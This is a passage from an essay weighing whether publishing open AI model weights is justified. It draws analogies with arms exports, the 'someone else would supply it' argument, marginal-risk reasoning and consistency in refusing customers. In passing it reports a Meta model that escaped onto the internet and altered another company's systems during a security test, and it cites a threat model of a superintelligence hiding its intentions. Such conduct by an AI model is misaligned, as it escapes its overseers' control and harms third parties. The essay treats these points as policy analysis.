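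- **No release:** the developer withholds a model that it cannot release safely. They accept that this may leave most of the world without access to some models.

They leave the exact thresholds for government AI safety institutes to set with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. One approach they recommend is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a defined standard.

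Until such thresholds exist, two developers could both accept the scheme and still make opposite decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about, but the example still shows how much a decision can depend on which company makes it.

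Verified download also looks risky for the most dangerous models, because one careless or dishonest researcher can leak the weights to everyone. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week the weights were circulating on the internet. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the sandbox seems much the better choice.

### Withholding frontier weights

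Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, thinks developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he argues that open models this capable are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". Since users can remove its restrictions, a sufficiently advanced open model will do what even the worst of them want.

He does not oppose all open models. He says people can reasonably disagree about how capable a model must be before this matters, and admits that the level has turned out higher than he expected. He also treats whether a release is unsafe and whether it is worthwhile as separate questions. But he expects open models to match Claude Mythos at hacking within about a year. The world will then have to fix enough security flaws in time or live with the consequences, and will face the same problem with the next generation of models.

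Mowshowitz finds the comparison with open-source software unconvincing, because nobody can read a model's weights and spot bugs the way many programmers can with open-source code. He suggests that researchers could study a model's inner workings without the developer putting the weights online.

His most interesting reply is to people who value openness as a protection against concentrated power. He argues that if dangerous models are on everybody's computers, a government may be able to prevent disasters only by monitoring what everybody does with them. In that case, withholding the weights would have left people freer. The argument depends on the harm being very large, since governments accept smaller risks, such as those from kitchen knives, without monitoring every owner. It is quite plausible for a model that could help start a pandemic.

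He has not shown, however, that nothing can fix this. A trained refusal is easy to remove, but teaching a model something it never learned takes data, money and skill. Moonshot's attempt to leave out cybersecurity data achieved little, perhaps because hacking overlaps so heavily with ordinary programming. Leaving out specialised virology data may work better. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules. Özcan and colleagues describe methods for making models resist tampering or forget dangerous material, though these are at an early stage.

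A safeguard in a published model has to withstand everything anyone tries for as long as the files exist, because the developer cannot repair it the way it could repair one in a closed model. A developer would therefore need very good evidence that its safeguards will survive release, although Mowshowitz may be wrong that no safeguard could.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects open weights to cause serious harm but has decided not to campaign against them. He explains why in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He likes the idea of an AI that belongs to its user, and fears that people who depend on a few companies' models could end up as "corporate serfs". But he doubts that open release can last.

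His reasoning is mostly about politics. He says people hate paying for precautions against a disaster that has not happened, and overreact once it has. He therefore thinks campaigners should use their influence on prevention only where waiting for the first, smaller disaster would be too late. He includes a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes criminal hacking because, although hackers using open models might do billions of dollars' worth of damage, governments would then step in.

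Bioterrorism worries him more, but he points out that most bioterrorists are ineffective. The median number of deaths in the attacks by individuals and groups that Wikipedia lists is zero. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack with anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one. He expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything. A campaign for a ban before then would have to defeat a strong and sincere coalition, and he thinks it would use up all the campaigners' goodwill and still fail.

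Alexander himself gives the best argument against this. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between AI making attacks twice as deadly and making them a thousand times as deadly, in which case the first warning would be the catastrophe. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should alarm people.

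An example with invented numbers shows how much his reply depends on timing. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt once every two years on average, and models take one year to go from slightly useful to extremely dangerous. If attempts are independent, the chance of no attempt during that year is about 61 percent. If AI triples the rate of attempts, the chance falls to about 22 percent, which is a big improvement but still an alarming chance of getting no warning from bioterrorists.

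A ban after the first disaster would also leave in circulation the model used for the anthrax letters, and any stronger models released before the government acted. Waiting until then to impose a ban is safe only if none of those stronger models is much more dangerous than the one used for the letters.

Recent evidence for Alexander's prediction about governments is mixed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security firm CrowdStrike caught hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike announced this in October 2026, and the United States had not banned open weights by early December. The attacks may have been too small to count as the first disaster in his prediction, or governments may react less reliably than he thinks.

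Even if Alexander is right about when to campaign, his argument does not help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights. A campaigner who waits fails to prevent a harm, but a developer who publishes provides the means for it and cannot excuse this by predicting that the government will stop the next developer once enough people have died.

### What each side stands to gain

Almost everyone in this argument has something at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that how a company makes money helps predict its view. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every additional model people use. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to go public, sell access to closed models, so free competitors could force down their prices. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop companies from training models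 on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Those competitors also have a commercial motive. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares them to the telecoms company Huawei because they give the weights away and sell the products and services around them. Redis, the company behind the database that Sanfilippo created, signed the letter. Mowshowitz and Alexander sell writing rather than models, and Özcan and colleagues work for a think tank, but all of them have public positions to defend.

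OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they mostly sell closed models. Mowshowitz does not count this in the letter's favour because, he argues, they gave up nothing by signing. He describes many of the other signatories as businesses that want to make models cheap so they can sell more of the products and services people use with them.

He may be right about their motives, but Nvidia would profit from open models whether or not defenders need them, so its profit isn't evidence either way. Similarly, if Anthropic talks about biological weapons to protect its sales, as some suspect, that doesn't make the weapons less dangerous. A company's interests matter more when the public has to take its word for something, such as the result of a private safety test, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing.

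### What governments have done

The US government has mostly left open weights unregulated. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that they did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration never enforced the controls. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said America needed the best open models "for America to export", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models* (2025). The Commerce Department formally withdrew the controls in November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed the control on model weights.

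The White House set up a voluntary scheme in August 2026 for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the details.

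MacCarthy illustrates how odd this exemption is with Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta then planned to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2, which would exempt that version from the scheme. The government would check models that their developers can still switch off, but not open models, which nobody can switch off. Mowshowitz describes a similar gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down on request, but it would exempt open models.

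Officials worry more about Chinese open models, but they have not restricted those either. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose which Chinese models they use.

Export controls could be only a partial solution. Khawam argues, in the legal publication Lawfare, that they can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The June order worked only because Anthropic could turn its models off. Chips are a more promising target because a government can control them before anyone has trained the model. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent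 large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The European Union has gone further towards treating open and closed models alike. In its voluntary code of practice of July 2025, it advises developers of both to adopt basic safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code's guidance for open models focuses on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model.

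China has proposed the strictest rules, although its companies publish most of the best open models. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would require an export licence for the weights of certain large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the requirement would apply to a model that had at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the technologies that companies could not export at all, including AI that is very good at producing malicious code and evading defences.

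China's draft export rules exempt anything already public, as Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports. This gives developers a reason to publish quickly. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the draft's size limit, about three weeks after the draft appeared. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* also mentions automatic licences for open-source exports, which might make the whole system a formality. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the rules as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

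Chinese developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of their latest open models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship.

The American scheme and the Chinese draft both focus on hacking, and none of the AI export bans Colville lists concerns biological weapons. The table shows how each position applies to a model that would give substantial help with lethal weapons.

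| Position | What should happen to the model | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the open letter | No general prohibition on open weights; protections against demonstrated harms | Whether a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm |
| antirez | Leave the dangerous science out of an open version, and let an international body judge its safety | Whether users could put the knowledge back |
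| Amodei, for Anthropic | Test it before release, whether it is open or closed | What happens if it fails |
| Özcan and colleagues | Limit it to vetted researchers or a sandbox, or don't release it | Where the thresholds lie |
| Mowshowitz | Don't publish the weights | How capable a model must be before this applies |
| Alexander | Expect harm, but don't campaign for a ban before the first serious incident | Whether that incident would come early enough, and be small enough, to serve as a warning |

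## Whether it matters that someone else would supply

When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it relied partly on a comparison with models that people could already use. Arms exporters have long used a similar defence. In September 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* quotes the response of Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, who called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States.

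Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument. It has three steps:

1. If this supplier refuses, another will provide the same thing, in the same quantity and at about the same price and time.
2. So the victims will be no worse off if this supplier goes ahead.
3. A supply that leaves nobody worse off is permissible.

Step 1 is a prediction about other suppliers and step 3 is a moral principle, so an objection to one does not count against the other. Many people who dislike the argument object to both.

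### The chemist and the baked beans

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the best-known defence of the moral principle in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) summarise the paper. One of its cases is a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks it would be better if nobody did such work, but he knows someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts that taking the job is not wrong if it really makes no difference.

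Glover also thinks people reach that conclusion far too easily. Suppose 100 villagers are each about to eat 100 baked beans, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches disappear. Glover says each bandit has taken 100 beans, or one lunch, and should answer for that much harm instead of none.

This principle applies to a dealer who sends one crate of rifles to a war that a hundred dealers are supplying. It doesn't apply to the chemist, because all the bandits take beans but only one person gets the job. For cases like his, Glover looks for side effects. Some actions set off what he calls spirals, as when a party loses a few votes, starts to look hopeless and loses many more. A well-known chemist who refused the job might make the next candidate hesitate too. Glover also worries that if everyone accepted the excuse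 that someone else would do the job anyway, they would use it for plenty of work that does make a difference.

### How often the substitute is real

Hammond's argument fits tear gas well, because many firms make it. In June 2019, as much larger protests began, Britain stopped licensing new sales of crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong. By the end of the year, the Hong Kong police were reportedly using gas from mainland China. Frans van Anraat could not have made the same argument about the mustard-gas ingredient he sold to Iraq, because he had become Iraq's only supplier of it.

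Christensen thinks exporters should presume that a sale will make a difference until they have evidence that it won't. Customers usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as a lower price or faster delivery, and they lose that advantage if the supplier refuses. Suppose an air force has $200 million to spend, and two states compete to sell it missiles at $1 million each. If one withdraws and the other raises its price to $1.25 million, the air force gets 160 missiles instead of 200, even though someone else still supplied it.

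An exporter also has to look at the evidence on whether someone else would supply the buyer. Christensen imagines an official who approves a sale to a brutal regime without doing so. Even if someone else would have supplied it, she gambled with other people's lives. The British government did something similar in July 2015, when it gave a firm an open licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of tear gas and other riot-control equipment. It keeps no record of the value of sales under such licences, so it can't know that the sales made no difference.

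One supplier's decision may also affect what others decide. People defended arming South Africa under apartheid by arguing that others would do so anyway, and for years some governments did sell it weapons that others had refused to sell. But in 1977 the UN Security Council made an arms embargo compulsory for all states. Some weapons still got through, and South Africa built more of its own, but building them was slower and more expensive than buying them. A government that assumed other sellers would always step in would have had little reason to vote for the embargo.

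### The arithmetic of replacement

A supplier is seldom certain that another would replace it. If its supply would lead to D wrongful deaths, and there is a probability p that an equivalent would arrive anyway at the same time, then:

added deaths = D × (1 − p)

In the 200-missile example, with invented numbers, the war will last another twelve months and the missiles will wrongfully kill five civilians a month, or 60 in total. If there is an 80 percent chance that another state would supply the same missiles just as quickly, the sale adds an expected 60 × 0.2 = 12 deaths. If replacement is certain, the sale adds none, which is the case Hammond had in mind.

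Delay changes the result considerably. If the other state is certain to supply the missiles but needs four months, the sale adds the deaths of those four months, which is 20. If there is only an 80 percent chance that it will supply them, again after four months, the sale adds 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 deaths. That is more than twice the figure for a substitute that arrives at once. (The war ends on the same date in all these cases. If the air force simply fired the same missiles four months later, most of the deaths would come later too.)

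The same discount applies to the good that the missiles do. If an exporter says its missiles will help stop an invasion, but is 80 percent sure that someone else would have sent them, it can claim only a fifth of the lives they save. If it is completely sure, its sale doesn't change how many people are saved or killed, only who gets paid.

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights six months before a rival publishes an equally capable open model. While either model is available, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. If the rival is certain to publish, the early release adds 50 expected deaths. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of publishing, and no equivalent would otherwise appear for five years, the release adds 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 500 = 95. More than half of those deaths come from the one-in-ten chance that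 the rival holds back. The developer therefore needs to know whether the rival will publish, as well as when its model will be ready. A rival's plans can change, as Alibaba's did when it withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Publishing early also makes later attacks more dangerous if hospitals and security teams would have used the six months to prepare, but it may help them if they need the model itself to prepare. It may also speed up the rival's release, because rivals can study and build on published weights.

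The formula is misleading when many suppliers are waiting. Suppose ten developers will be ready to publish at six-month intervals. The first adds only 50 expected deaths by publishing, because the second would soon have published anyway. Once the first has published, the other nine add none. But if all ten held back for five years, they would prevent 500 expected deaths. Each developer's calculation is correct, but the ten results add up to only 50, a tenth of the harm. A developer acting alone can't do much about this, but a government that can bind all ten should use the larger figure.

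### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Even if another supplier would certainly step in, a supplier may still wrong the people its weapons kill. Barry and Øverland, who developed the account of enabling harm, think people can have a duty not to contribute to a harm that would have happened without them. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) sets out their example and criticises their explanation of it. In the example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty others shovel garden waste into the lake until the water covers the island and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have drowned even if Tom had stayed at home.

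Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. Barry and Øverland think Tom's reason to stay at home is that his load might be among those that actually drown Robinson. If people tip in their waste one after another, the first forty loads drown him and the last eleven contribute nothing, and Tom doesn't know which group his load will be in.

The 2019 paper objects that this gives no reason to people who know they will come too late. It also objects that ordinary benefits can easily outweigh a small chance of contributing, and that one person's share of a very large harm may be trivial, such as the contribution of one SUV joyride to a drought. These are good objections when the harm is climate change, but they do not help an arms exporter much. If its missile hits an apartment block, the exporter certainly contributed and its share was not trivial, while the state that would have replaced it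 contributed nothing.

The paper also asks the harder question of why contributing matters at all if the victim would have died anyway. Barry and Øverland could reply that Tom changes exactly when and how Robinson dies, but a family killed by a French missile is no better off than if the missile had been British.

Cases of direct killing suggest that contributing matters even when someone else would do the same. Christensen borrows one from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier is about to shoot a villager and offers a traveller called Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it would surely be wrong for Jim to shoot him. Christensen points out that Jim has to intend the death, whereas an exporter's plan succeeds as soon as the customer has paid. The exporter is more like the earlier shopkeeper, who sells a knife to a man who has said he will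 stab his wife. The shopkeeper does not intend her death, and if there were another knife shop next door, he could not save her by refusing. Still, few people would say that the other shop clears him of blame.

Some courts do not excuse a party just because the harm would have happened without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. He would still have fallen ill if any one of the mines had not exposed him, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

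If another supplier would certainly make the sale, refusing would not save lives, so that reason to refuse is gone. A supplier that goes ahead still shares responsibility for the harm and may owe the victims compensation. But avoiding a share of responsibility is probably a weaker reason to refuse than saving lives. If a sale would save one extra person and otherwise make no difference, it is hard to believe that the supplier should refuse just to avoid taking part.

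### The insult in an arms sale

Christensen wants a reply that would persuade even people who, like Glover, care only about consequences. He therefore looks for a harm that a substitute supplier would not have caused anyway, and finds one in what arms dealing communicates to its victims. People whose government gasses them can reasonably conclude that the state supplying the gas does not think they matter. That conclusion hurts them, and Christensen calls this an *expressed harm*. The harm depends on what the victims reasonably believe about the exporter. Even a state that sells only when it expects to make no difference can therefore cause it, because the victims cannot know that this is its policy.

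But another state's sale might insult them just as much, in which case refusing to sell would spare them neither the insult nor the gas. Christensen answers that offers are different from sales, because only one state can fill a particular order, but several can bid for it, and each bid adds an insult. Every two years London hosts a large arms fair, to which the British government has invited delegations from Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. If Britain had not invited them, no other country's invitation would have replaced Britain's.

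The inconsequence argument does miss this harm, but the harm is more of an objection to advertising weapons than to selling them. A state could stop holding arms fairs and quietly fill the orders that arrive. Christensen rejects secrecy because the arms trade needs openness for other reasons, such as exposing corruption. He may be right, but then his argument depends largely on those reasons. The insult is also a small harm compared with a death, and Christensen accepts that it is not always decisive.

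He suggests that exporters give away some of the money from a sale, which would be a good way to show they believe the sale changes only who gets paid. An exporter that believes this should find it easier than most to do so. After selling tear gas to the Hong Kong police, for example, Britain could have given a large share of the proceeds to the pro-democracy movement.

### When a worse supplier is waiting

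The inconsequence argument is strongest when the substitute would do more harm. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. A laboratory offers George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. George could slow the research by taking the job. Williams nevertheless thought George would be right to refuse, because people should not have to abandon their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

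Companies face similar choices. The Canadian oil company Talisman had a stake in a project in Sudan, whose government was using oil revenue to fight a war that killed a great many civilians. Under pressure from campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to an Indian state company. Production continued, and the new owner was less likely to listen to campaigners.

Suppose a careful exporter would inspect the results of air strikes and withhold further missiles after bad ones, so that its sale would lead to 40 wrongful deaths, while a careless rival's sale would lead to 100. If the rival would sell with probability p if the careful exporter refused, the careful sale changes the expected number of deaths by 40 − 100p. At p = 0.9 it prevents 50 expected deaths, at p = 0.4 it makes no difference, and at p = 0.2 it adds 20.

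Several things would have to be true for this to justify a sale:

- The exporter has good evidence that the rival is willing and able to deliver.
- The careful sale replaces the rival's. An air force that buys from both just ends up with more missiles.
- The exporter really does inspect the strikes, and stops deliveries when it finds bad ones.
- The expected saving in lives is large enough to allow for mistakes about the rival.
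- No better option is available, such as an embargo that both exporters would respect.

These conditions are demanding, but a sale could meet them. If one did, refusing it only to avoid complicity would be hard to justify to the people who would die as a result. An exporter that went ahead should still compensate the victims of its own missiles and press for rules that would stop both sellers. It should also be suspicious of its own reasoning, since almost every supplier thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

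The argument does much less to justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A careful developer's model does not replace a careless one's, because anyone can download both, and a murderer will choose whichever is more useful to him. By publishing, the careful developer also gives up the monitoring and refusals that made it more careful.

### Marginal risk

AI researchers reason about replacement in terms of *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and other suppliers already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to establish the idea, and found that many studies of the dangers of open models gave too little evidence of the risk the models added. Evidence that a model can explain something dangerous doesn't show marginal risk if a search engine explains it just as well.

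*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method for assessing how much risk publishing a model's weights adds. The researcher describes the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and assesses how well existing defences deal with it. The researcher then gives evidence of what publishing the weights would add, assesses how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, existing spam filters catch many fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes such emails may add less risk than it seems to.

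NTIA used the same comparison in its July 2024 report on open models and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They write that a release adds little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

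A comparison with models already on the internet is more reliable than Hammond's claim about what the police could have bought, because nobody can withdraw published weights and so the substitute is certain to exist. A comparison with a model that a rival plans to publish relies on a forecast. In both cases, marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, and a developer needs a further argument to show that adding it is permissible.

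Some companies also use the comparison to decide how strictly to protect their own models. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, let the company reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

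Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this well, since they often know little about a rival's safeguards. Even if a company had perfect information, making its own model less strict would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist may just use the model he has heard of, and if that model has become less strict, it may help him when it would previously have refused.

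### Small risks that add up

A more basic difficulty is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 20 percent over the models already available. After ten releases the chance is about six times its starting level, though every developer could truthfully report a modest increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and finds that developers often don't make clear whether they are using a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

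The machine-learning researcher David Krueger rejects marginal-risk arguments more bluntly in the blog post *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable. He is right, but a correct calculation of marginal risk would also show that the laboratory is unacceptable, because two such laboratories create nearly twice the risk of one. The example works better against people who treat a rival's recklessness as permission for their own. Krueger's stronger objection is that a developer can make the marginal risk of each release as small as it likes by releasing more often, in smaller steps, without slowing down overall.

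One of his readers replied with an example in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10 percent chance of making it safe if it does. The first developer to build one determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is about 86 percent with two developers and about 89 percent with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, even though the situation is clearly unsafe.

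*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) gives a reason to distrust a developer's claim that its own step is too small to matter. In the paper's example, a machine is connected to a victim, and a thousand people can each raise its power by one level. The victim can't tell any level from the next, but level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible. It seems to follow that each person may raise the power, because one more level never makes the victim worse off.

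Elga tests this with two lotteries, each with 1,000 equally likely tickets. The tickets in the first set the machine to levels 0 to 999. Each ticket in the second sets it one level higher, from 1 to 1,000. If one more level never makes the victim worse off, then the second lottery is no worse whichever ticket comes up, and it is permissible to choose it. But both lotteries contain levels 1 to 999, so the second only replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of no pain with an equal chance of horrible pain, which is obviously worse for the victim. So either some single steps do make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even if it is certain not to make anyone worse off.

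This counts against developers who each raise the machine's level slightly and treat their own contribution as zero. Like Glover's bandits, they should count their share, however small. The point does not refute Hammond, since a substitute seller would have left the machine at the same level.

They could also measure it against a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk if nobody used language models, largely from historical records, and then estimates how much the models add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed standard could hold back a company whose rivals are less strict, while a moving one may allow "risk creep". Tse and colleagues want developers to keep assessing what each release adds and to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a different threshold.

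Developers could report both figures. The comparison with current models shows what one company's decision changes, and the comparison with a fixed year shows the combined effect of all companies. If the total is too high, a company that adds very little can't fix the problem by holding back on its own, so governments would need to set a limit that applies to every developer.

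## Consistency between customers

Most suppliers serve some customers and refuse others. A state may sell missiles to one government but not to a neighbouring one, and an AI company may let an army use its model to analyse intelligence but not to select targets. Refused customers often complain of double standards, as do campaigners who think the suppliers should have refused everybody.

### What consistency requires

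The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral judgements are *universalizable*, meaning that anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of every other act like it in all relevant respects. A name can't be one of those respects, so "it is wrong to arm Syria" isn't a moral principle until the speaker says what about Syria makes it wrong, such as that its government bombs hospitals.

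A universal principle can still be very detailed. A state might refuse guided missiles to any air force that hit apartment blocks in its last campaign and has not punished anyone for it. It could then turn down one air force and supply another with a similar record if the second had investigated its strikes and punished those responsible. Hare's principle only requires the state to apply the same rule to every customer.

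Governments often justify a sale by saying that the buyer is an ally. Every state could follow the rule of arming its own allies, so a British minister who relies on that rule can't object when Iran arms Iran's allies. Most ministers would want to add that Britain's ally is a democracy or is defending itself, but then that further reason, rather than the alliance, has to justify the sale.

Hare's best-known example is about debt. Adam owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. Ben wants to jail Adam, but if he says he ought to, he must accept that Carl ought to jail him. An arms exporter can apply the same test. If it says it may sell bombs to a government that is shelling rebellious towns, it must accept that a foreign state may sell the same bombs to someone shelling the exporter's own towns in the same circumstances.

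Some people pass this test with terrible principles. Hare discusses a fanatical Nazi who sincerely thinks that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Similarly, an arms dealer who would sell to anybody, including his own country's enemies, is consistent.

### Inconsistency, selectivity and hypocrisy

Suppose a government refuses to sell rifles to the police of Northland because they shoot peaceful protesters, but sells them to the police of Southland, who do the same. Critics might accuse it of three things, which people often confuse.

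- **An inconsistent principle:** ministers say that arming police who shoot protesters is always wrong, and also that what Southland's police do is none of their business. They can't hold both views, so they must change what they believe.
- **A principle applied selectively:** ministers have a perfectly good rule, but officials enforce it against Northland and overlook the reports about Southland, which buys more. They need to change what they do.
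- **Hypocrisy:** ministers publicly condemn another exporter for arming Southland's police while doing so themselves.

Philosophers usually discuss hypocrisy as a problem of *standing*, meaning a person's entitlement to blame others. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites protect themselves from the blame they direct at other people, and so treat other people's interests as less important than their own. The other exporter can fairly question these ministers' right to lecture it. But that doesn't make it any better to arm Southland's police, and a critic who sells no rifles could make the same criticism.

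A government that supplies Southland but refuses Northland can become consistent by refusing both or by supplying both. If it is wrong to arm police who shoot protesters, supplying Northland as well would add a second wrong. The inconsistency therefore shows that the government has made a mistake, but not which decision was the mistake. If ministers will never give up the Southland contract, refusing only Northland is still better than refusing neither.

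If supply is optional, there may be no inconsistency. A firm that turns down Northland because it is busy has not said that selling there would be wrong, so it has much less to explain than a firm that refuses on principle.

### Saudi Arabia and Israel

Britain has applied much the same test to two friendly air forces, with different results. Saudi Arabia and its allies bombed Yemen partly with British-made aircraft and bombs. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not assessed whether past strikes broke humanitarian law. Ministers then made the assessment and began granting licences again in July 2020. They accepted that some strikes might have broken the law but called them isolated incidents, although the Ministry of Defence had by then logged more than 500 allegations. The High Court upheld the decision in 2023.

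Ministers suspended licences for Israel in 2024 because they found a clear risk. They based that finding on Israel's restrictions on aid and its treatment of detainees, and said they could not reach a conclusion about the air strikes.

The treatment of detainees may be a relevant difference between the cases. Aid is a less convincing one, because the Saudi-led coalition had restricted shipments of food and fuel to Yemen while the United Nations was warning of famine. Some of Israel's supporters complained that Britain was singling out a democracy that had been attacked, and opponents of the arms trade had long said that Saudi Arabia should lose its licences. The comparison supports both complaints equally, so choosing between them requires examining the strikes and what British equipment contributed to them. With so many allegations on file, "isolated incidents" looks like the weaker of the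 two findings, but that judgement rests on the evidence from Yemen and doesn't depend on the comparison with Israel.

Treating one customer differently over time can be consistent if the facts have changed. When Britain stopped licensing new crowd-control sales to Hong Kong, the police there were using far more force than in 2014. But Christensen points out that Britain did not revoke existing licences. Keeping them is hard to defend, because tear gas sold under an old licence does the same harm as tear gas sold under a new one.

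### What Anthropic supplied and what it refused

The most public recent argument about consistency began with a contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the department had used a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

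Anthropic gave the department more freedom than it gave its ordinary customers. The terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also allowed weapons development. The terms prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision.

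These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had it. It therefore had little more control in these respects than a developer that publishes its model's weights, although it knew who its customer was and the customer had agreed to the terms.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei explained why in a statement published on 26 February 2026. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

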